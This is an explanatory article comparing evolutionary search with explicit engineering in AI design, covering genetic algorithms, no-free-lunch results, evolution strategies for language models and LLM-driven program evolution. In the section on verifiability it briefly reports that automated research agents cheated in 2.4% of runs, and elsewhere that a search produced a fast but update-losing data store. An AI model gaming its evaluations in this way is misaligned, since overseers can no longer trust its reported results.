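# When evolutionary search suits AI design problems and when explicit engineering is needed

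## What is the difference between searching for a design and engineering one?

People design artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways, search and explicit engineering. In search, a computer generates many possible designs, scores them automatically, and keeps the ones that score well. In explicit engineering, a person or a program assembles the design from parts whose behaviour is already understood, and can explain why the whole meets its requirement. Most AI systems combine the two. A chatbot's neural network is found by searching over billions of numerical settings, while the software that passes text to the network and runs the chips is mostly explicitly engineered.

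A candidate is one design that a search produces, such as a program, a network structure or a circuit. The search space is the set of all candidates the search could produce. The evaluator is the automatic procedure that scores or rejects each candidate. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones and selects among the results.

### The evolutionary loop

*Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm* reproduces an example from the computer scientist David Goldberg that is small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, so it is easy to see how well the search is doing.

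The first decision is the representation, the form in which the computer stores a candidate. Here each candidate is a string of five binary digits, so 01101 stands for 13. The evaluator squares the number. The search begins with four random strings, which stand for 13, 24, 8 and 19.

In the selection step, the computer draws four parents at random, each with a chance proportional to its score, so 24 has a 49% chance on each draw and 8 has about 5%. In Goldberg's run, the computer draws 24 twice, 13 and 19 once each, and 8 not at all. In the variation step, it pairs the parents, cuts both strings of a pair at the same random place and swaps the tails, which is called crossover. Cutting 11000 (24) and 10011 (19) after the second digit gives 11011 (27) and 10000 (16). The other pair gives 12 and 25. The evaluator scores the four new strings and the loop starts again.

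| Stage | Candidates | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13, 24, 8, 19 | 293 | 576 |
| After one round | 12, 25, 27, 16 | 439 | 729 |
| After two rounds | 27, 16, 25, 27 | 585 | 729 |

The average has doubled, but the run is stuck below 31, which is 11111 in binary. After the first round, only one string, 01100 (12), still had a 1 in third place, and it was not selected in the second draw. Crossover can only rearrange digits that the population still holds, so it can't produce anything above 27 (11011). The usual remedy is mutation, a small random change to one candidate. Flipping the third digit of 27 gives 31.

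*What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, a chapter of Eiben and Smith's textbook, sets out the same loop in general form, ending when a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out. Eiben and Smith point out that variation has to suit the representation (flipping a digit means nothing if the candidates are tree-shaped programs), whereas selection needs only the scores. This lets the loop work on many kinds of problem, but it also means that how a candidate works doesn't affect whether it is kept.

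Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, fits the pattern but uses a single candidate instead of a population. The candidate is one setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The evaluator is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The computer directly calculates the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and the variation is a small step in that direction.

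*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a simple evolutionary scheme is equivalent, on average, to gradient descent in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. The scheme adds random noise of variance σ² to every weight of one network. It keeps the change if the loss U does not rise, and if U rises by ΔU it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is. Downhill steps survive more often than uphill ones, so the average surviving step points downhill. The weights x move on average as dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The result does not extend to schemes in which candidates exchange parts or the network's structure changes.

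Other evolutionary methods use gradient steps themselves. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes evolution strategies that estimate a gradient from the scores of a whole population, including the bad candidates, and then follow it. The methods are still not equally efficient. In *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, from the same book, a small network for reading handwritten digits reached 98.9% accuracy on new images with gradient training, 98.1% with the best evolutionary method and 82.4% with a simple genetic algorithm, in one run of each.

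Program evolution, which is evolutionary search over source code, changes the variation step instead. Eiben and Smith accept that a variation operator can use knowledge of the problem, though they prefer to reserve the word "mutation" for random, unbiased change. Today a language model usually makes the changes. It receives a program that scored well and writes an altered version, which the evaluator then runs. These changes are far from random, and the model may write a sensible reason beside each one, but the search still selects programs by their scores.

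### Building from parts

Explicit engineering starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the design must do. For a program that sorts integers, the specification has two clauses. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurred there. (Without the second clause, a program that always returned an empty list would qualify.)

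The engineer then picks parts with known behaviour, here comparing two numbers and moving a number along a list, and combines them in a way that can be shown to sort correctly. One simple method takes the numbers one at a time and slides each into its place among those already taken. The first number is in order on its own, and if the numbers taken so far are in order, sliding the next one into place keeps them in order. The whole list is therefore in order at the end, with no numbers lost or added. This argument covers lists of every length, and the engineer has it before running the program.

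The eight queens puzzle, which is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, can be solved by either method. A constructive program adds one queen at a time on a safe square and backs up when no safe square is left. This takes a lot of trial and error, but every partial board obeys the rule, so a finished board must obey it too. Eiben and Smith's evolutionary version starts with full boards, nearly all of them wrong, and selects for fewer attacking pairs until a board has none.

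Even there, some engineering came before the search. Eiben and Smith represent a board as an ordering of the numbers 1 to 8, which puts exactly one queen in each row and each column. Queens can then attack each other only along diagonals, so the evaluator only has to count diagonal conflicts. This representation cuts the search space from about 4.4 billion boards to 40,320.

### Construction and factorization

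In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed that this way of working, which Flint calls design, alternates between construction and factorization. Construction is putting materials together until something works. Factorization is reorganising the result into pieces that can each be described simply and accurately. For example, a programmer might wrap fifty lines of subtle code in a function and note that it takes a formula and a starting point and returns a nearby minimum. People can then use the function without thinking about the code inside it.

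Flint calls such a piece, together with its description, an abstraction layer. The description is accurate if someone can treat the piece as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. A design is comprehensible if its parts are comprehensible and only a limited amount of joining work connects them at each level. A reviewer can then work down level by level, checking each description against the parts beneath it, without holding the whole design in mind.

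Construction and factorization have to keep pace with each other, because code that is built without being factored becomes tangled and its own programmers start to misuse it, while factoring too early produces neat divisions of a problem that nobody understands yet.

Flint also took notes every ten minutes during about five hours spent writing a small tool for setting up cloud-computing projects. When the cloud service returned a "forbidden" error, Flint followed the usual web conventions and assumed a login problem, and spent time on the wrong repair before discovering that the service returned the same error for projects that did not exist yet. Flint presents the notes as informal, and one programmer's record of a fairly routine job is weak support for a general theory. But the notes show how Flint used a failed run to correct an explanation of the service, which then guided the code,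 whereas a low score in an evolutionary loop only makes a candidate less likely to survive.

Flint describes search as construction without factorization. Most of the programs that could pass a given evaluation are tangled, and tidy ones don't ordinarily score higher, so a search will normally return a tangled program. Researchers dispute whether a search could also produce good explanations.

### Grounds for trust

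Flint's main example is sorting. Suppose that many lives depend on a program sorting integers without a single error, and that the builder has never heard of the textbook algorithms. The builder can train a neural network to sort or write an algorithm from scratch.

The task is well suited to training because the builder knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples, and understands the full range of inputs. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not deploy it, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest integer, and the builder has little evidence of how the network behaves beyond them. To trust the network, Flint would analyze it layer by layer, writing fragments of ordinary code for what each portion seemed to do, until the fragments added up to an argument that the whole network sorts correctly. This is laborious, and a programmer who writes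 a sorting algorithm by hand has that argument from the start.

The example depends on the difference between testing and formal verification. Testing checks a design's behaviour on a sample of inputs, while formal verification proves that the design meets its specification on every input the specification covers, usually with software that checks each step of the proof. Even a program that takes only a list of ten 32-bit integers has about 2 × 10^96 possible inputs, so a billion tests would cover almost none of them. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the program's steps. However, it shows only that the program meets the specification, which may be wrong or leave out a requirement. Both techniques can be used on engineered and evolved designs. Engineers test their programs constantly, and a proof about an evolved program is as valid as any other, if someone can find it.

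One reader objected that Flint's story is persuasive because of its stakes. The reader argued that nobody should build a system in which a single bad sort kills people, and said that after several million successful tests on the kind of input the system will meet, they would trust the network over a human sorter. Flint granted that the requirement was unrealistic, but maintained that advanced AI systems will need some properties that hold at every step, and that outside testing alone cannot establish these. The example shows that there are stronger grounds for trusting the written algorithm than the network, but it doesn't establish how often anyone needs grounds that strong.

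Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Flint by proposing a sharper distinction between things that work because of their explanation and things that work because of their evaluation. The sorting algorithm works because the argument about sliding numbers into place is true. If the argument had contained a mistake, the program would probably have failed at the same point. The network works because training moved it away from weights that sorted badly. An explanation written afterwards, true or false, would not change its behavior. Christiano suspected that searching for a network and an explanation together might be just as bad for safety, since the explanation would still not be the reason the network worked.

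Flint was less sure that the explanation has to play this causal role. An air conditioner's owner needs the manual to describe the machine accurately, even though the manual doesn't make it run. But Flint doubted that a search could tell a true description from a convincing false one, so the two nearly agreed on the practical point.

Christiano did not offer the test as a clean division. Most artifacts work for both reasons, because an engineer usually has to try a design and revise it a few times. Many also work because they resemble things that worked before, which is neither an argument for the new design nor an evaluation of it. The answer can also differ between parts of one system. *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, as a combination of design and search.

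### An early statement of the trade-off

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson described much of this in *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), a short essay in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that designed systems are predictable, efficient and controllable, and that engineers can reuse their parts elsewhere. But designed systems also break easily, and engineers had so far used design to solve only simple problems. Evolved systems are robust and well adapted to their surroundings, but they have what Jurvetson called "subsystem inscrutability", meaning that people may understand the evolutionary process and still not know how its product works inside. Engineers then need to do serious reverse engineering before they can improve the interior by reasoning about it or reuse a part in another system. His example was a sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis had evolved.

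Jurvetson counted the training of neural networks among the methods that imitate evolution. That still holds up, since his complaint that evolved systems are inscrutable is now common about trained networks. His case against designed systems is weaker, because it relies on the remark that Microsoft Word takes up more space than the human genome, and size is a poor guide to how hard a problem a system has solved. Evolved systems are also not always inscrutable. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* describes a network for balancing two poles on a moving cart, found by NEAT, a method that evolves a network's structure along with its weights. The network has only one hidden unit, which makes it much easier to understand than most, and an engineer can see that the unit detects whether the poles are falling towards each other or apart.

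## What makes a design problem suitable for evolutionary search?

Evolutionary search gets nearly all of its information about a problem from the evaluator's scores. How well it works depends mostly on whether the scores of bad candidates guide the search towards better ones, and on how many candidates the evaluator can score within the budget.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits every method that gathers information only by scoring candidates. Take a finite search space and a finite set of possible scores, and list every way of assigning scores to candidates. On average over the whole list, all search algorithms do equally well, and blind guessing does as well as any of them. (The theorem assumes that an algorithm never scores the same candidate twice. Evolutionary algorithms often do, which takes them outside it,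 as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out, but a repeat gains them nothing.)

Suppose an algorithm is searching three candidates, A, B and C, for one that scores 1, and each can score 0 or 1. There are eight possible assignments of scores. Whichever candidate the algorithm tries first scores 1 in four of them, and whichever it tries second scores 1 in two of the remaining four. A rule such as "if A fails, try C, because C is less like A" can't help, since B and C are still as likely to succeed as they were before A failed.

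The theorem has less bearing on real problems than this suggests, because most of the assignments in the average have no pattern. Igel and Toussaint give a sharper version in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, which states that all algorithms perform equally on a set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. Closure means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates produces another problem in the set.

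Few sets have this property. With three candidates and two scores, 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems are closed. With 32 candidates, about 2^33 of the 2^4,294,967,296 sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint also argue, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, that the problem classes people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. For example, two delivery routes that differ only in the order of two neighbouring stops usually have similar lengths. Shuffling the lengths among the routes would destroy that similarity, and no real road map would produce the result. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that search among neighbouring candidates can beat blind search when neighbours have sufficiently similar scores.

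So evolution may still do better than guessing on real problems, but the theorem means that its generality, or its success elsewhere, isn't enough reason to recommend it. There has to be some reason to think that similar candidates will score similarly on the problem at hand. The theorem doesn't apply to a programmer who derives a sorting method from the definition of ascending order, because that programmer isn't choosing between candidates by their scores.

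### Partial credit

Runtime analysis is the theory of how many evaluations a search needs. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) describes its standard model, in which an algorithm repeatedly submits a candidate and receives a score until it first submits an optimal one.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm in this field is the (1+1) EA, which has one parent and one child. It starts with a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. On average it flips one bit per step, but it sometimes flips several or none.

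Theorists have studied this algorithm on several artificial scoring functions. In the four below, the best string is all 1s. The functions differ only in how they score the other strings, of which there are about 10^30 when n = 100.

OneMax scores a string of n bits by its number of 1s. A step flips one particular 0 and nothing else with probability about 1/(en), where e is 2.718. If i zeros remain, the chance of an improvement is at least about i/(en), so the expected wait is at most about en/i. For a 100-bit string, that is about five evaluations with 50 zeros left and about 270 with one left. Adding up the waits gives en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of n, so the total is about e n ln n, or 1,250 evaluations for 100 bits.

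LeadingOnes counts only the 1s before the first 0. A string with sixty 1s, a 0 and then thirty-nine more 1s scores 60. Only flipping that 0 can raise the score, and the same step must leave all the leading 1s unchanged, so each improvement takes between n and en evaluations. The bits after the first 0 are random, so many are already 1 when the search reaches them, and it skips about half of the possible scores. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) adds up the waits exactly and gets about 0.86n², or about 8,600 evaluations for this string length.

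Jump is OneMax with a gap of low scores just below the optimum. With 100 bits and a gap of 3, the score rises with the number of 1s up to 97, drops sharply at 98 and 99, and is highest at 100. The search reaches 97 quickly but then rejects every step to 98 or 99, so it has to flip the last three 0s at once and leave the other 97 bits unchanged. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives the probability of this as n^−3(1 − 1/n)^(n−3), which for 100 bits means an average wait of about 2.65 million evaluations. Increasing the gap by 1 multiplies the wait by roughly 100.

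Needle gives the all-1s string a score of 1 and every other string 0. The algorithm accepts every change and wanders at random, so it needs on the order of 2^n evaluations.

| Function | What an imperfect string scores | Growth | Evaluations for 100 bits | Effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | One point per correct bit | e n ln n | about 1,250 | about 2.3 times as many |
| LeadingOnes | One point per correct bit before the first error | 0.86n² | about 8,600 | 4 times |
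| Jump, gap 3 | As OneMax, except just below the top | e n³ | about 2.65 million | about 8 times |
| Needle | Nothing | 2^n | about 10^30 | about 10^30 times |

A larger population doesn't remove the difficulty of Jump. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) notes that the standard population versions still need at least the order of n^k evaluations to cross a gap of k, regardless of the numbers of parents and children. Crossover helps, but the proven speedup for a classic algorithm with natural settings is only a factor of n.

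Needle can't be improved if nobody knows where the needle is. Shuffling the scores only moves the needle to another string, so the set of all Needle problems is closed under permutation and the no-free-lunch theorem applies fully. At a billion evaluations per second, trying every string would take about 40 trillion years.

A problem isn't always hard just because the (1+1) EA is slow on it, though. Lehre had a language-model agent design search algorithms together with computer-checked proofs of their speed. On a problem called CycleUncover, the (1+1) EA needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with n, while the agent's algorithm, which also had to rely on scores alone, needs on the order of n².

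The person who writes the evaluator often decides which of these functions a design problem resembles. If the candidates are sorting programs, an evaluator that awards a point only when a program sorts every test list perfectly makes the problem close to Needle. An evaluator that counts how many pairs of numbers are in the right order gives half-working programs partial credit, so search can build on them. Search may still reach a trap like the one in Jump, where every small change to a fairly good program lowers its score.

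### Evolvability

In 2007, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of which useful functions evolution can reach, a question that the order-of-growth results for toy problems like OneMax and Needle don't settle. In Valiant's model, every input has an ideal response, and a candidate's score is how often it agrees with the ideal on inputs drawn from some distribution. Each generation can include only a limited number of variants and test them on a limited number of inputs. A class of functions is evolvable if selection on these scores gets close to any ideal in the class within a number of generations, variants and tests that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

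Monotone conjunctions are evolvable when every combination of input bits is equally likely. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs "true" only when every bit in a chosen set is 1, such as "bits 1, 2 and 3 are all on". If that rule is the ideal, a candidate that checks three wrong bits still agrees with it on 78% of inputs, because both rules usually output "false". Agreement rises to 81% with one correct bit, 88% with two and 100% with three. Each correct swap raises the score, so selection can find them one at a time.

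*Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013), a survey of Valiant's work, outlines the proof. Each variant of a rule adds a bit, removes one or swaps one for another. The proof only needs short rules, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, because a long conjunction is almost never true and a short one can closely approximate it.

Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a chosen group are on. Suppose the ideal function uses bits 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate uses bits 1, 2 and 4. The two agree exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a candidate with one wrong bit scores the same as a candidate with every bit wrong.

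Allowing candidates that aren't parity functions doesn't solve this problem. If correlation is scaled so that 0 means agreement on half the inputs and 1 means agreement on all of them, the squares of any candidate's correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1. A candidate can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 parity functions, out of the 2^100 that exist for 100 bits. Nearly every score the search collects will be indistinguishable from zero, whichever candidates it tries.

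Yet parity is easy for an engineer. Each example, with its correct answer, gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the group, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A little over 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for the whole group by elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. Scoring a candidate by its average agreement with the examples discards almost all of the information they contain.

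The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman made this precise by showing that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when an efficient algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries alone (recounted in Yu and Zhou, 2009, *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability*). Each query returns, with some error, how strongly one proposed function correlates with the ideal. The elimination method does not qualify because it needs the individual examples.

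Changing the score can change what is evolvable. Valiant's original score counts each answer as simply right or wrong. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2011) uses scores such as squared error, which distinguish small errors from large ones. With these scores, rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold are evolvable under any distribution of inputs, without performance dropping along the way. These rules include conjunctions, and whether those were evolvable under every distribution had been a main open problem of the original model.

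These limits apply when selection uses overall scores and variation isn't guided by any knowledge of the answer. A language model that recognises a parity problem could write the elimination method in a single change. The idea would come from the model's training, and the evaluator would only confirm that it works.

### Gradients and evolution strategies

A neural network usually provides much more information than a score. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, one backward pass gives its slope for every weight. Testing a random change to the weights gives only one number, the change in score along that direction. In a space of d weights, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so thirty random directions in a model with 7 billion weights should capture about four billionths of it. Evolving the weights therefore discards information when an exact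 gradient is available with a reasonable amount of compute.

Researchers therefore expected evolution strategies to scale poorly. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights or fewer. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion weights with a population of 30. At each step, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then multiplies each copy's noise by how far that copy scored above or below the mean, and adds the average of the results to the original weights.

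Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared the method with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which sample answers and use gradients to make the high-scoring ones more likely. On a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies and to 32.5% with the best reinforcement-learning setting. Evolution strategies scored higher on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution-strategy settings for every model and tuned the reinforcement learning separately for each.

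Part of the explanation is that the gradient in reinforcement learning is also an estimate. A Countdown answer earns a reward only at the end, and the reward doesn't show which words deserved the credit. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports, from related work, that the loss has appreciable curvature in only a few directions during fine-tuning, which helps to explain how 30 samples can be enough despite the billions of weights.

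The size of the advantage is in doubt, however. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared the same evolution-strategies code with a different implementation of GRPO. Evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it, and the paper suggests that the implementation, the settings or the scoring may account for the different result. It also found that models trained with evolution strategies lost more of their earlier abilities than those trained with GRPO, possibly because evolution strategies make larger changes spread over more of the weights.

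Evolution strategies only run the model forwards, so they also avoid the memory that a backward pass needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduced the computing resources needed for the random changes by building each one from two thin matrices, a method called EGGROLL. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that this adds under 0.1% to the sampling error in a layer 4,096 units wide, on a simplified model of the score. They also halved the number of evaluations per direction. With the same running time, their version beat EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen fine-tuning settings, on models of up to 14 billion weights, and never did significantly worse.

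Evolution strategies can work well when a trained model already does part of the task and the score arrives only at the end, or when memory is limited. Evolution also suits designs that aren't sets of continuous numbers, such as program code, because they have no gradient to follow.

### Conditions from practice

Audrey Cheng, Shu Liu and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley have applied program evolution to computer systems. Their 2025 paper, *Barbarians at the Gate*, lists the properties that made problems suitable in their experience.

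Evolutionary search suits problems where the change can be confined to one part of the system. A scheduler, a cache manager or a load balancer is a small piece of code with a clear boundary, so a language model can rewrite it without touching the rest. A consensus protocol, which lets several computers agree on a shared record, is a poor fit because it depends on how the code for storage, messages and failure detection works together.

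The evaluation should also reliably rank candidates and check that they still do the same job. For a load balancer, it's easy to measure how evenly the work is spread and to check that every request reached a copy of the right service. But no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily rewritten database query still returns the same results. Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, gave an automated search $50 to build a fast data store and got one that was fast but lost updates.

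Each evaluation should also take little time and compute, since a search may need hundreds or thousands of them. Cheng and colleagues don't expect evolution to do as well on problems that can be stated for a standard solver, such as one for integer linear programming, which means choosing whole numbers that maximise a weighted sum within linear limits. When such a solver finishes, it has also proved that no better solution exists, whereas evolution returns the best candidate it found without that proof.

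These are lessons from the group's own projects, and nobody has tested them by running the same search on matched suitable and unsuitable problems. They also don't guarantee success. In the follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), searches for cheap routes for copying data between clouds were quick and inexpensive to run, but none beat the published method.

The list omits partial credit, although it matters most in the runtime results. A likely reason for the omission is that speed and cost are already graded measures, so almost any systems problem has partial credit built in. The follow-up paper does recommend smooth scores and giving broken programs a low score instead of zero. In one run, repairing a program that had exceeded its 600-second limit led to a 2.6-second version, the best of the run.

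### A budget

A search costs roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the cost of writing and scoring each one. The time it takes is the number of candidates multiplied by the time for each, divided by how many can run at once. Most of the ten tasks in *Let the Barbarians In* took between one and five hours for 100 candidates, and none cost more than $30. The quickest took about 36 seconds and cost at most 15 cents per candidate. Zheng and colleagues needed about four hours to benchmark a single candidate under a realistic range of loads.

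The table applies these prices to the (1+1) EA results, with one candidate at a time.

| Score resembles | Evaluations | At 1 millisecond | At 36 seconds | At 15 cents | At 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 1,250 | 1.3 seconds | 12.5 hours | $188 | 7 months |
| LeadingOnes | 8,600 | 8.6 seconds | 3.6 days | $1,290 | 4 years |
| Jump, gap 3 | 2.65 million | 44 minutes | 3 years | $400,000 | 1,200 years |

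These aren't forecasts for program evolution, because a language model's changes are far better than random flips. But at four hours each, even 100 good guesses take 17 days to score one at a time. Scoring many candidates at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute, and candidates in the same batch can't build on each other.

A quick first test can save most of the evaluation time. Suppose a one-minute simulation rejects nine candidates in ten and the rest go on to a four-hour benchmark. Testing 100 candidates then takes about 42 hours instead of 400. This helps only if the simulation doesn't reject the best candidates. Evaluation time also depends on how accurate the scores must be. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) found that evaluation was typically the bottleneck in their searches, which score radio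 algorithms by repeated random simulation. Halving the random error in such a score takes four times as many simulations, which leaves time for only a quarter as many candidates.

### Does verifiability predict what AI can automate?

In 2025 the AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy proposed a broader version of the reliable-evaluation condition. They argued that the easier a task's results are to verify, the more easily AI will automate the task.

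Taken literally, this can't be quite right. Needle is perfectly verifiable, since one evaluation confirms the right string, but finding that string is hopeless. Verification helps a search only when there is also partial credit or a source of good guesses. Nor is verification strictly necessary, since language models learned to write decent letters largely from human examples, without an automatic test of a good letter. Still, the claim has some support as a rough guide to where AI research agents succeed.

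*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses a task with good measurements. Agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten unwanted behaviours in small open models, including deception and caving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and seeing their scores on three to five public benchmarks. A method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them.

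The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the breadth of the evaluator mattered. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they detected cheating.

The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers submitted ideas, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods all had noisy scores, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues share this reservation and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The study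 is good evidence that agents can make progress against a broad set of measurements, but not that they have better ideas than people.

Agents did much worse at a task without such measurements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Each model's margin of error was about 10 points either way, and nearly all of the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

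The low scores don't prove that the models' judgement was bad, because the answer key is based on researchers' opinions. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time. The 77% applies after discussion, and only to pairs on which they were confident and saw a large difference. Nobody ran the proposed projects to see which would have worked. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the announcement of *TASTE*, objected that people and models had too little time to form a considered view, with people getting roughly ten minutes per proposal.

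The two studies differ in task as well as verifiability, since one asked agents to produce methods and the other asked models to judge proposals. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) helps separate these two differences because it tests judgement using measured results. In its eight AI research tasks, the model only decides which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, while a separate, fixed agent writes the code. The model sees a score for each submission before choosing the next experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a given score with 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So models can do well at a task that depends on research judgement when feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made all eight tasks easy to verify, so it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain on a problem where the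 first clear result takes a year.

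## How do language models evolve programs, and how much does the evolution contribute?

Program evolution is older than language models. In the early 1990s the computer scientist John Koza popularised genetic programming, which applies the evolutionary loop to programs stored as trees. The expression (x + 3) × y, for example, is a multiplication with two branches, x + 3 and y. Crossover swaps a branch of one program with a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one. The new programs follow the grammar of the language, but most do nothing useful. Many improvements also need several edits at once, such as adding a variable and using it in two places. Random changes seldom make all of these edits together, so the search faces the same kind of gap as in Jump.

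A language model has learned from a lot of existing code, so it can write all of those edits in one go. Google DeepMind used this ability in FunSearch, presented in 2023. People wrote most of the program, and the model rewrote one short function inside it. To pack items into bins, for instance, the fixed part puts each arriving item into the bin with the highest priority, and the search evolves the function that calculates the priorities. FunSearch found packing rules that beat the classical ones. It also found large cap sets, which are sets of points on a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of 140 independent runs produced the cap-set result.

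Later systems use plain-language text as well as code. EoH (2024) evolves each program together with a short description of the idea behind it. In ReEvo (2024), the language model compares two programs and writes down why one is better, and this note guides the next change.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) can change whole codebases instead of a single function. Two Gemini models propose the changes, a fast one that generates many ideas and a stronger one that generates fewer but better ones. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

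### One iteration

AlphaEvolve's code is private, but OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation, works in much the same way. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) describe the loop and their settings in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*.

OpenEvolve starts each iteration by choosing a parent program. With these settings, it picks from the top fifth of programs by score 70% of the time and from the rest 30% of the time. It sometimes chooses weaker programs because one of them may lead to a better design.

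OpenEvolve then builds a prompt from a description of the problem, the parent's code, the three best programs so far and two more for variety. The language model replies with an edit to the parent or a complete new program. The evaluator scores the result in stages, starting with a quick test.

The program and its score then go into an archive. OpenEvolve's archive sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual program can survive beside a higher-scoring one. To protect variety on a larger scale, the system also runs five separate populations, called islands. After every 50 new programs, it copies the best tenth of each island's population to the next island in a ring. If one island converges on a mediocre idea, the others may still hold different ones.

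Other frameworks carry out the same steps differently. According to Cheng and colleagues, who compared three frameworks, GEPA chooses parents from the programs that do best on particular test cases, even if their average score is lower. It shows the language model how the parent behaved on a few cases, and runs the full evaluation only if the child improves on those. ShinkaEvolve accepts only correct programs as parents and favours unusual ones and those with few children. Every ten iterations, it has a language model review summaries of the programs so far and write recommendations for the next ones.

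In all of these systems, people still choose the starting program, the evaluator and the part of the code that the model may change.

### Expert placement and spot instances

One of Cheng and colleagues' cases concerns mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs, the chips that run the model. If two popular experts share a GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it. Demand for each expert shifts with the incoming text, so the system must rearrange the experts often and quickly.

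The placement algorithm decides which busy experts to duplicate and which GPU gets each copy. Cheng and colleagues evaluated it with a 168-line simulator that replayed changing loads from two public datasets. The score gave equal weight to the algorithm's running time and its balance, which is the average load per GPU divided by the largest load (1 is perfect).

The search began with an open-source algorithm from the AI company DeepSeek. The algorithm sorts the experts by load and assigns each in turn to the least loaded GPU with room. It took 693 milliseconds and reached a balance of 0.66. A private version from an unnamed AI company reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds by avoiding the one-at-a-time loop. ShinkaEvolve produced a program that reached the same balance in 1.51 milliseconds.

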